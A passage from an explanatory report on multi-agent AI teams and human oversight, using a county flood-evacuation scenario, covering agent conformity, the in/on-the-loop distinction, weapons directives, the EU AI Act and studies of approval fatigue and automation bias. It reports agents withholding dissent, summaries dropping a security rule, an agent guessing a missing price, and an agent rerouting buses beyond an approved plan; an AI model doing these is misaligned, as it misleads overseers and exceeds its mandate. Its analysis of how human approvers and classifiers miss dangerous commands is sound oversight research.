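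Ni and Zou also looked inside the models. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out "Spain", which appears nowhere in the conversation. In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the peers' answer still carried traces of the original country, strong in one model and fainter in the other two. Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, but it suggests that counting the agents who agree at the end can overstate how many the discussion persuaded.

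Not every change of answer is conformity, though. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. When the researchers asked each agent to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, 37 percent of answers changed. For 29.3 percent of the answers that did not change, the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing what its peers had chosen. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time after the agents had read one another's full reasoning, the same as after each had reconsidered alone.

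Whether a correct minority can win the others over depends on how often it speaks up. In a mathematical model by Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, an outvoted agent states the majority's answer with probability c, and having done so adopts it privately with probability a. Agents that see open dissent may reconsider, and g is the net rate at which this moves them toward the correct answer. A small correct minority grows only if c is below

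c* = g / (g + a)

With g = 0.6 and a = 0.5, c* is 0.55, so a team that starts out wrong stays wrong if outvoted agents go along with the majority more than 55 percent of the time.

The researchers estimated these rates for nine models by asking each agent for a public answer and, separately, a private one. Teams gained less from discussion the further c rose above c*. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. For models that reason at length before answering, c stayed above c* under every instruction, mainly because these models more often adopted the majority's answer in private as well. The same pattern held on two of three outside benchmarks and was unclear on the third.

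### What a merged recommendation leaves out

When an orchestrator merges several answers, it can drop the most important details. In an example from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), one agent stated that the software had to come from an approved private registry and labelled this rule a "Critical Security Constraint". The agent that merged the work wrote a complete deployment plan but omitted the rule.

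The largest audit of such losses, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), examined 14,400 medical cases handled by six kinds of agent team. In 5.1 percent of cases, the team overrode a minority that had the right answer. In one case, an agent saw that a patient's ventricles were enlarged, but the final answer kept the majority's view that they were normal. In another, three specialist agents chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the agent that merged their answers described the conflict as a difference in terminology. An AI auditor produced the counts. Medical experts checked 400 of its judgements and found 48 false alarms and six misses, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

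Discussion among agents can also hide how weak a source is. Unsupported observations, such as a misread image, appeared in 16.6 percent of the audited cases. In one of these, an agent mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp, the others built on the mistake, and the team agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Because the later agents worked from the conversation instead of the image, the mistake gained support each time an agent repeated it. Similarly, the planner, the road agent and the critic could all repeat the river agent's forecast that the bridge will flood at 05:00. The officer would then see four agents agreeing on a single forecast, which may rest on one gauge.

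Merging can also hide the options that the team rejected, or replace them with a compromise that no agent proposed. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), answers that one model blended from several others in a single step lost to a single model's answer 82 percent of the time. Choosing the best candidate worked much better than blending. Agents in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) compromised even when the researchers told them which member was the expert, and their teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of the expert's performance. A plan to evacuate half of Eastbank could use up the buses and still leave people on the wrong side of the bridge, though it might look like a sensible compromise.

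### What the decision-maker would need to see

The most informative votes are those the agents cast before reading one another's answers. The software has to store them at that point, because an orchestrator that writes its summary at the end may have only the final positions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) found that summaries preserved disagreement more reliably when the system combined the individual views explicitly before writing any prose.

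Zhu and colleagues would have a unanimous medical recommendation come with the vote distribution, the dissenters' reasons, any changes between rounds, the unresolved contradictions and a trail back to the evidence. For the duty officer, all of this could fit in a short note:

> The agent team recommends evacuating all of Eastbank now. Before discussion, three of the five agents expected water on the bridge road by 05:00, and afterward all five did. All five used the same upstream gauge, last read at 02:10, and nobody has checked it against another gauge. The team rejected clearing the lowest streets and waiting for the 03:00 reading, because the last bus would then reach the bridge at the same time as the water. The agents were right in 34 of the last 40 forecasts on which they agreed.

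The officer can do more with this than with "all agents agree." For example, she could phone someone who can see the bridge. She can also see from the record that the agents were right in 34 of the 40 cases (85 percent) where they all agreed. That figure doesn't depend on assuming the agents are independent, but 40 cases give only a rough estimate.

The size of the first majority also matters. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time produce a correct majority 93.8 percent of the time, but an eight-to-six majority is correct only 84.5 percent of the time. They also recommend keeping a minority warning of serious harm visible even when the system presents a single answer. Their work is theoretical, and they leave it to future experiments to test which way of showing a split leads people to better decisions.

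### Varying the models, the roles and the data

If copies of one model share their errors, a designer can try to make the agents differ, most obviously by using different models. Some combinations overlap less than others. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, the answer patterns of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a correlation of 0.65, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the other models. These figures reflect right answers as well as errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that differences in how models were made predict how much they fail together.

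The company name is a poor guide to these differences. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all of the second kind. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven companies reduced the panel's worth to 1.93 votes. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation to 0.20 would raise the worth of nine judges from 2.2 to 3.5 votes, so a designer would do better to choose models by measuring how much their errors overlap on past cases than by company.

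Giving agents specialist roles helps less than the titles suggest. The audit by Zhu and colleagues found that in 42.7 percent of cases an agent with a specialist title failed to reason like a specialist. One system assigned a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon to a microscope slide that called for a pathologist. The titles also did harm, because the step that merged the agents' answers sometimes favored an agent for its role without checking the evidence.

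Giving agents different data can make their errors less correlated, even when they use the same model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that used the same model but different inputs to sort speakers at city council meetings. Individually, they were right 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7 percent. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time, so varying the inputs achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

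Agents with different data also have more to tell one another. Mansuri and colleagues found that withholding was lowest on the benchmark where each agent held a clue that ruled out one option, which gave it a clear reason to object. The county could apply this by giving one agent the river gauges, another the rainfall radar and a third the camera on the bridge. A broken gauge would then affect only one agent's answer, as long as all three answered before seeing one another's findings.

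## What "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

Suppose the duty officer never reads the recommendation that arrives at 02:16 because she is in the corridor dealing with a burst pipe. The county's software settings then determine what happens to Eastbank. If the evacuation order needs her approval, no alerts go out and the buses stay in the depot. If the software sends the order unless she cancels it, phones start ringing in Eastbank while she is still in the corridor.

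An officer is in the loop if the order needs their approval, and on the loop if they can only cancel it. If nobody can approve or stop the order before it takes effect, people are out of the loop. The easiest way to tell the first two roles apart is to ask what happens if the officer does nothing. The order does not take effect if the officer is in the loop, but it does if they are on the loop. Anyone can check this in the software's settings, without guessing how attentive the officer is.

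The roles also fail in different ways when the officer is absent. In the loop, nobody approves the evacuation order, which may leave 600 people behind a flooded bridge, while on the loop, nobody stops a mistaken order, which may send them out into the rain. So neither role is safer for every decision. Requiring approval makes most sense where a wrong action would do more harm than a delay and can't be undone, as with a missile strike.

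### Where the terms come from

In control engineering, a loop is a circuit that keeps correcting itself. For example, a thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who divided control systems into those with a person in the circuit and those without. It meant only that a person was part of the circuit, whether or not that person had the authority to decide.

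*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes three traditions of putting a person "in the loop", which have since merged. In aviation the person prevents accidents, in debates about weapons the person authorises an attack, and in machine learning the person's corrections help train the model. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's request today may be doing all three at once.

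Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew finer distinctions in 1978, while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles at MIT. Their scale, slightly shortened here, has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has worked out | In the loop |
| 2 | Works out the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | In the loop |
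| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | In the loop |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | On the loop |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then tells the person what it did | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
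| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to tell the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell anyone | Out of the loop |

The last column applies the modern terms, which keep only two of the nine boundaries between levels. "In the loop" therefore covers both an officer who drew up the evacuation plan herself and an officer who approved a plan she had never thought about. Level 6 also changed when Sheridan restated the scale in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. The person had previously had "plenty of time" to stop the action, but now had only a restricted time to veto it.

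Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic applied the three terms to weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012). By their definitions, an in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command", an on-the-loop weapon acts under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input. They also counted a supervised weapon as out of the loop if the supervision was too limited to matter, which is an early description of nominal oversight, a formal human role that cannot change the outcome.

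DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop these terms, partly because whether someone is "in" or "on" the loop depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for decisions about whether to use the system and where to steer, and on the loop for decisions about how closely to follow the next car. This is a good objection to asking whether "a human is in the loop" of a whole operation. It has much less force once someone names the decision, because a question such as "Does the order to Eastbank need the officer's approval?" has a yes-or-no answer.

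### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The American military's main rule on the subject is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This leaves open whether a person must approve each attack.

The directive's categories correspond roughly to the three roles. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is close to in the loop, though a homing missile that nobody can recall also counts if a person chose its target. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while an operator can stop it, which is on the loop. Any other autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Many autonomous weapons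 need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive bans none of the three categories. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 update, told reporters then that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

The main dispute has been over the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgement is or who determines it. The organisation also noted that "shall" had become "will" in the new version, which a Pentagon official attributed to the department's style guide. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, treats the standard as flexible but still requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand a system,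 intervene in it and override it. On that reading, a person on the loop can satisfy the directive.

On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. A Washington Examiner commentary that week, *Trump’s AI mandate*, still treated the update as pending, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

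The memorandum only hints at the direction of the revision. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could do that, and arguably someone who finds out after the event and corrects the system for next time could too.

The memorandum also revoked the previous administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. This rare explicit in-the-loop rule seems to have lapsed as White House policy, although a planned classified annex may address this. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch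 a nuclear weapon, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The same bill would turn the directive's standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that it would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the senators have not said what that judgment would involve, so the old dispute would move from the Pentagon to the courts and Congress.

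Officials promise more human control than the directive requires. One told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's category for weapons that act without further intervention. Bloomberg found a different emphasis in the military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the story, the new text looks ahead to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about it, the Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the reply describes the present. But the strength of the Pentagon's assurance depends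 on which decisions it regards as critical, and it did not list them.

The directive does not cover agent teams that only give advice. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and the Department of Defense also exempts cyberspace capabilities, so neither a planning team nor the Army's network-hunting agents fall under it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that view, some of the agents that now prepare targeting options could come under the directive, though an agent that drafts a supply plan presumably would not.

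### Approving a decision and shaping the options

In a 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that each step of the decision cycle, from gathering information to carrying out the decision, can have its own level of automation. This idea matters more for agent teams than the scale itself.

In the flood team, information-gathering is at about level 8 or 9, because the river agent picks its gauges without having to report which. The planner and the critic analyse the findings at a similar level. Selecting the decision is at level 5, because the evacuation order needs the officer's approval, which puts her in the loop for that step. She is out of the loop for nearly everything that led to it.

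Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, place this problem low on their five-level scale, at the second level, which they call advisory AI. At this level a person is still the primary authority, but the system's framing of a situation begins to affect how that person sees it before they deliberate. They write that early AI tools for intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the choices people perceive before review begins. The essay gives no figures for this, so it is better to treat it as an informed claim than as a measurement.

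A commander whose human staff narrows the choices is still considered in control. The comparison is fair, but a commander usually tells the staff beforehand what the plan must achieve, can question the officer who wrote an option, and knows from experience who tends to be overcautious. Colonel Bell of the 101st Airborne left both the commander's intent and the drafting of courses of action to people. A less drastic arrangement would let the duty officer set criteria before the agents begin. She could tell them at 02:10 that every plan must move the care home first. She would then help shape the options as well as approve one.

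### Five cases

The cases below all involve a person with real authority, and a county could truthfully describe most of them as "human in the loop".

| Case | If the officer does nothing | Her role |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses among three options that the agents wrote | No order goes out | In the loop for the choice, out of the loop for the drafting |
| An order goes out after three minutes unless she vetoes it | The order goes out | On the loop |
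| She approves forty orders with one click | No order goes out | In the loop for the batch, at best on the loop for each order she does not open |
| She approves a plan and agents carry out the steps | The plan does not start | In the loop for the plan, on or out of the loop for the steps |
| She approves an order after reading an AI-written summary | No order goes out | In the loop for the order, out of the loop for what the summary includes |

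The agents offer to evacuate all of Eastbank, evacuate the lowest streets, or wait for the next gauge reading. Nobody has suggested moving people on foot to a church on high ground inside the district, which would not require the bridge. The officer can choose freely among the three options and still be unable to choose the best plan. She has more control if she can reject all three, write her own plan, or ask what the team discarded. If the screen only lets her pick one of the three, she is choosing between decisions the agents have already made.

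**The three-minute veto.** The order will go out at 02:19 unless the officer cancels it. She has doubts about the shelter beds, but ringing the school to check takes five minutes, so she would have to cancel without knowing whether she is right. For this error, the intervention window (the time between a problem becoming visible and the last moment at which someone can prevent its effect) is too short to be useful. A pause button would help her more than a cancel button, because she could ring the school and then let the order go. A log entry of "no objection" may mean that she agreed or that she was in the corridor, and the software cannot distinguish the two.

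**Forty orders at once.** The county sends separate orders for forty streets, and the officer approves them all in one decision. If she opened four of them, her review coverage, the share of recommendations that a person examines, was 10 percent. The test from the start of this section works here if one applies it to each order. If she does nothing about Mill Lane in particular, its order goes out with the rest. For the 36 unopened orders she is on the loop at most, and her chance to object ends when she approves the batch. This may be reasonable if the orders differ only in the street name, but it is a poor arrangement if one of them sends the people on a street the wrong way.

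Suppose an officer approves a plan to send twelve buses over a bridge, and agents carry it out by assigning drivers, texting residents and closing roads. At 03:40 a lorry blocks the bridge, and the planning agent reroutes four buses along a farm track. The officer never approved that route, and she can stop it only if someone shows it to her in time. People disagree about what to call someone in her position. DiNapoli notes that one might put a person who gives the initial order on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, has called such a person out of the loop. It is clearer to list which choices the plan settled and ask about each of the others separately. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, an assumption that fails here when the agent changes the route.

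She approves the evacuation order after reading only an AI-written summary, which describes moving Eastbank's residents to the school by bus. The order itself also sends the care home's residents by bus, although several of them need ambulances. The software's settings would not show that she approved an order she hadn't read, because they do require her approval. The orchestrator wrote both the summary and the order, so an error in its understanding would probably appear in both. She needs a way to open the order and its sources, and enough time to check at least the parts that could hurt someone.

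Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop determines who must act to start or stop a decision. The cases differ much more in whether the person could have noticed a problem and acted on it.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe a human role that makes a difference. The British non-profit Article 36 introduced the phrase into the weapons debate in 2013. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, reports that 42 states called for such control in a joint statement at UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2025. NATO instead uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The British defence ministry uses "appropriate human oversight" in one document and "meaningful human control" in another.

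In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

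For the flood team, tracking means that the plan changes when the planner learns that some residents cannot board a bus, because the officer cares about those residents. Tracing fails if neither the officer nor the county manager who bought the software knows that the forecast depends on one gauge.

Neither condition requires human approval, so a system could meet both while running out of the loop, provided that its designers had understood it well enough and built the right reasons into it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and they also hold that pressing a button does not by itself put a person in control. That is a strength of their account in the case of the forty orders. But an organisation that wanted to remove the operator could use the account to claim that control now lies in the design. How much judgement people can exercise at the design stage is a separate question,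 and it depends on how well they can foresee the situations in which the system will act.

Tracking is also hard to check. The designer, the commander and the people in the target area may have conflicting reasons, and the account needs a way to determine whose are relevant. A tester would have to change the facts that ought to matter and see whether the system's behaviour changes too. This is possible only for facts that someone has thought of.

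A more practical danger of tracing is that an organisation may look for someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the responsibility for a failure they had little control over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly guard against this by requiring that the person understand the system, but an organisation that only wants someone to hold responsible is likely to ignore that requirement.

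### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed conditions for the overseer, instead of for the system, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They argue that a person's oversight is effective only if all four of these hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. The cancel button has to stop the alerts, and someone has to be able to reach the bus drivers.
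- **Epistemic access.** The person can get at the relevant facts about the system and the situation. The officer can see when the gauge was last read and whether another gauge agrees.
- **Self-control.** The person can govern their own actions. An officer at the end of a double shift, or one whose manager is shouting at her to clear the queue, has less of it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person is trying to do what the role is for. An officer who wants to catch dangerous orders has them. One who wants an empty inbox before 03:00 does not.

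These conditions separate the five cases better than the loop terms do. The three-minute veto gives the officer power but almost no access to facts she could check. The AI summary limits her access in a way she may not notice. The farm track removes her power unless the stop button still works after the plan starts. An officer on the loop who has three hours, a live camera on the bridge and a working stop button meets the conditions more fully than an officer in the loop who signs for forty streets at a time.

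Discussions of oversight rarely include the fourth condition, which points to a common weakness. Mitchell and colleagues note that the person overseeing an agent is often its user, who wants the task done. Someone who asked an agent for a spreadsheet by noon has a reason to approve its next step whether or not the step is safe. The officer is in the same position at 02:55, when anything she holds back for checking may come too late.

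The terms "sufficient" power and "suitable" access, used by Sterz and colleagues, are as open to interpretation as "appropriate" judgement. However, people can argue about each condition separately and with evidence, for example by timing how long it takes to ring the school. The conditions also describe a capacity to oversee, so an officer may meet all of them and still overlook the wrong street name. Only tests can show how often that happens. Intentions are difficult to observe too. A county could check whether its officers ever stop an order, but an officer who never stops one may be receiving good advice.

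A person's ability to meet the conditions also depends on the organisation around them. In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring, but that tenet has no effect on a system that nobody monitors. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, though the sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the division that helps to teach the guidelines was authorised to have ten staff in 2023 and had filled three posts as of February.

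### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States in turning these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes, among other things, many AI systems in hiring, policing, critical infrastructure and medical devices. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

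- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and failures
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

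The powers to override and halt correspond to causal power, and the duties about understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. The clause on automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide recommendations for people to decide on, so the legislators had decision support in mind. The article does not address the overseer's intentions. Article 26 partly compensates for this by requiring the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

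Article 14 does not generally require a person in the loop. A provider could comply with a system that acts unless someone stops it, as long as the overseer can understand and halt it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

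The wording also leaves room for nominal oversight. The provider must make effective oversight possible, but neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of decisions per person. A county could buy a compliant system with a well-designed stop button and then give one officer forty orders to approve every hour. A regulator might object that she lacked the necessary support, but would have to rely on the general word "support" to make that argument.

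These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

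A cancer-treatment assistant like Oxford's would probably fall under the later date if a company sold it in the EU as a medical device. A European version of the flood team could fall under the earlier date, because the list of high-risk uses includes systems that set priorities for sending out emergency services. The Act does not apply to military systems, so a NATO headquarters in Europe that uses an agent team to generate courses of action has no duties under Article 14 if it uses the team only for defence.

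## How well people approve or reject machine advice

An officer who reviews a machine's recommendations can approve a bad one or reject a good one. Laws and directives mostly concern whether she gets the chance to decide. Much of the recent evidence on how well people decide comes from software developers, who may answer an agent's requests for permission dozens of times a day.

### Twenty wrong recommendations in a thousand

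Suppose the county's agent team sends its duty officers 1,000 recommendations over several years, 20 of which are wrong. The officers examine all 1,000. Their detection rate, the share of errors they notice in the recommendations they examine, is 70 percent. They also stop 5 percent of the good recommendations by mistake.

| | Officers stop it | Officers approve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | 14 | 6 | 20 |
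| Good recommendation | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

These officers are fairly good, yet 49 of their 63 stops are mistakes because good recommendations far outnumber bad ones. An officer who reviews her record will find that the agents were usually right when she disagreed with them, and she might reasonably decide to disagree less often.

Counting correct decisions would push her the same way, because the officers in the table decide correctly 945 times, while an officer who approved everything unread would do so 980 times. But that count gives a needless delay the same weight as a bus on a flooded bridge. Review prevents 14 bad orders and causes 49 needless stops, so, leaving aside the officers' time, it is worth having if a bad order does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a needless stop. That should easily be true of evacuation orders.

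Human review is harder to justify when agents make fewer mistakes. If only 2 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, the same officers would stop about 1.4 bad ones and 50 good ones. A bad order would then have to do about 36 times as much harm as a false stop for the review to be worthwhile. The officers would probably also catch a smaller share of the bad recommendations, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

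### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's suggestions, is clear when researchers plant wrong suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists reading mammograms suggested ratings, some of them wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists.

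Some people accept advice because they have no way to judge it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they check agents' work. One said he usually has to trust the model when the code uses a library he does not know. Another gives the same task to two agents and feels safer when they agree, but this is weak reassurance if both make the same mistakes.

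Anchoring differs from automation bias in that the first plan or number a person sees pulls their later judgement toward it, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. Telling people not to trust the software too much might therefore reduce automation bias, but it would do little about anchoring.

Anchoring and automation bias both seem to have affected a team in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, which Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe in *AI Command and Staff*. The team, on a course for theatre army staffs, used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran on GPT-4o, and asked it for solutions as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to see that it would not work. Even then, one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." The delay looks like anchoring, and the remark is a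 clear case of automation bias. Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay, though they describe their evidence as anecdotal.

An approver can also miss what the advice leaves out. In another War College exercise that month, Army strategists used the same assistant to help draft a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the assistant mentioned Taiwan, and checking the draft more carefully before approving it would not have added Taiwan. But the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the assistant's first recommendation, so people do not always stick to the first answer they get.

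Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think a problem through before they put it to the software. The duty officer could write down her own estimate of the deadline and which residents worry her most before she opens the 02:16 message. This would take a minute or two and give her something to compare the recommendation with.

Without such a standard of their own, people tend to judge whether the agent's method sounds sensible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that does tasks on the web. In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had guessed the youth price after failing to find it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

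In the second study, participants judged finished answers, two-thirds of which were wrong. They spotted 39 percent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is loose. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The researchers then built a better display around the list. It helped people find errors faster but not meaningfully more accurately, and people who missed an error were more confident than before.

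### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up. A developer whose agent has made forty harmless requests expects the forty-first to be harmless too, and reading it takes time whatever it contains. (A person who watches an agent that asks for nothing also loses attention, but for other reasons.)

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered questions about permission requests, 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so actual behavior is probably less careful.

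Fatigue affects some requests more than others. In the same survey, 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. People save their attention for requests that look risky, so harmful requests that look routine get less scrutiny. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt to run a set-up script seems routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. That study collected 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the software approve actions without asking.

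Commercial products make careful review difficult. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line. Previews of changed files and outlines of plans give reviewers much more information, but products rarely include them with requests to run a command.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful when approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the rest, 67 percent did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

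In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show what causes the gap, and its sample was not representative. But the result gives little support to the hope behind Article 14 of the EU's AI Act that overseers who are aware of automation bias will resist it.

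Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line records of what a change adds and removes) were less likely to carelessly approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The duty officer's equivalent would be a list of the streets, phones and buses that an order would affect.

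### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its programming agent, Claude Code, would stop asking most individual users and small teams to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. In the new default, called auto mode, an AI classifier allows or blocks each proposed action. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user.

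Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that informed the change. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

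The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and both missed 110. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6 percent of all the commands. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, much as the members of a model panel do.

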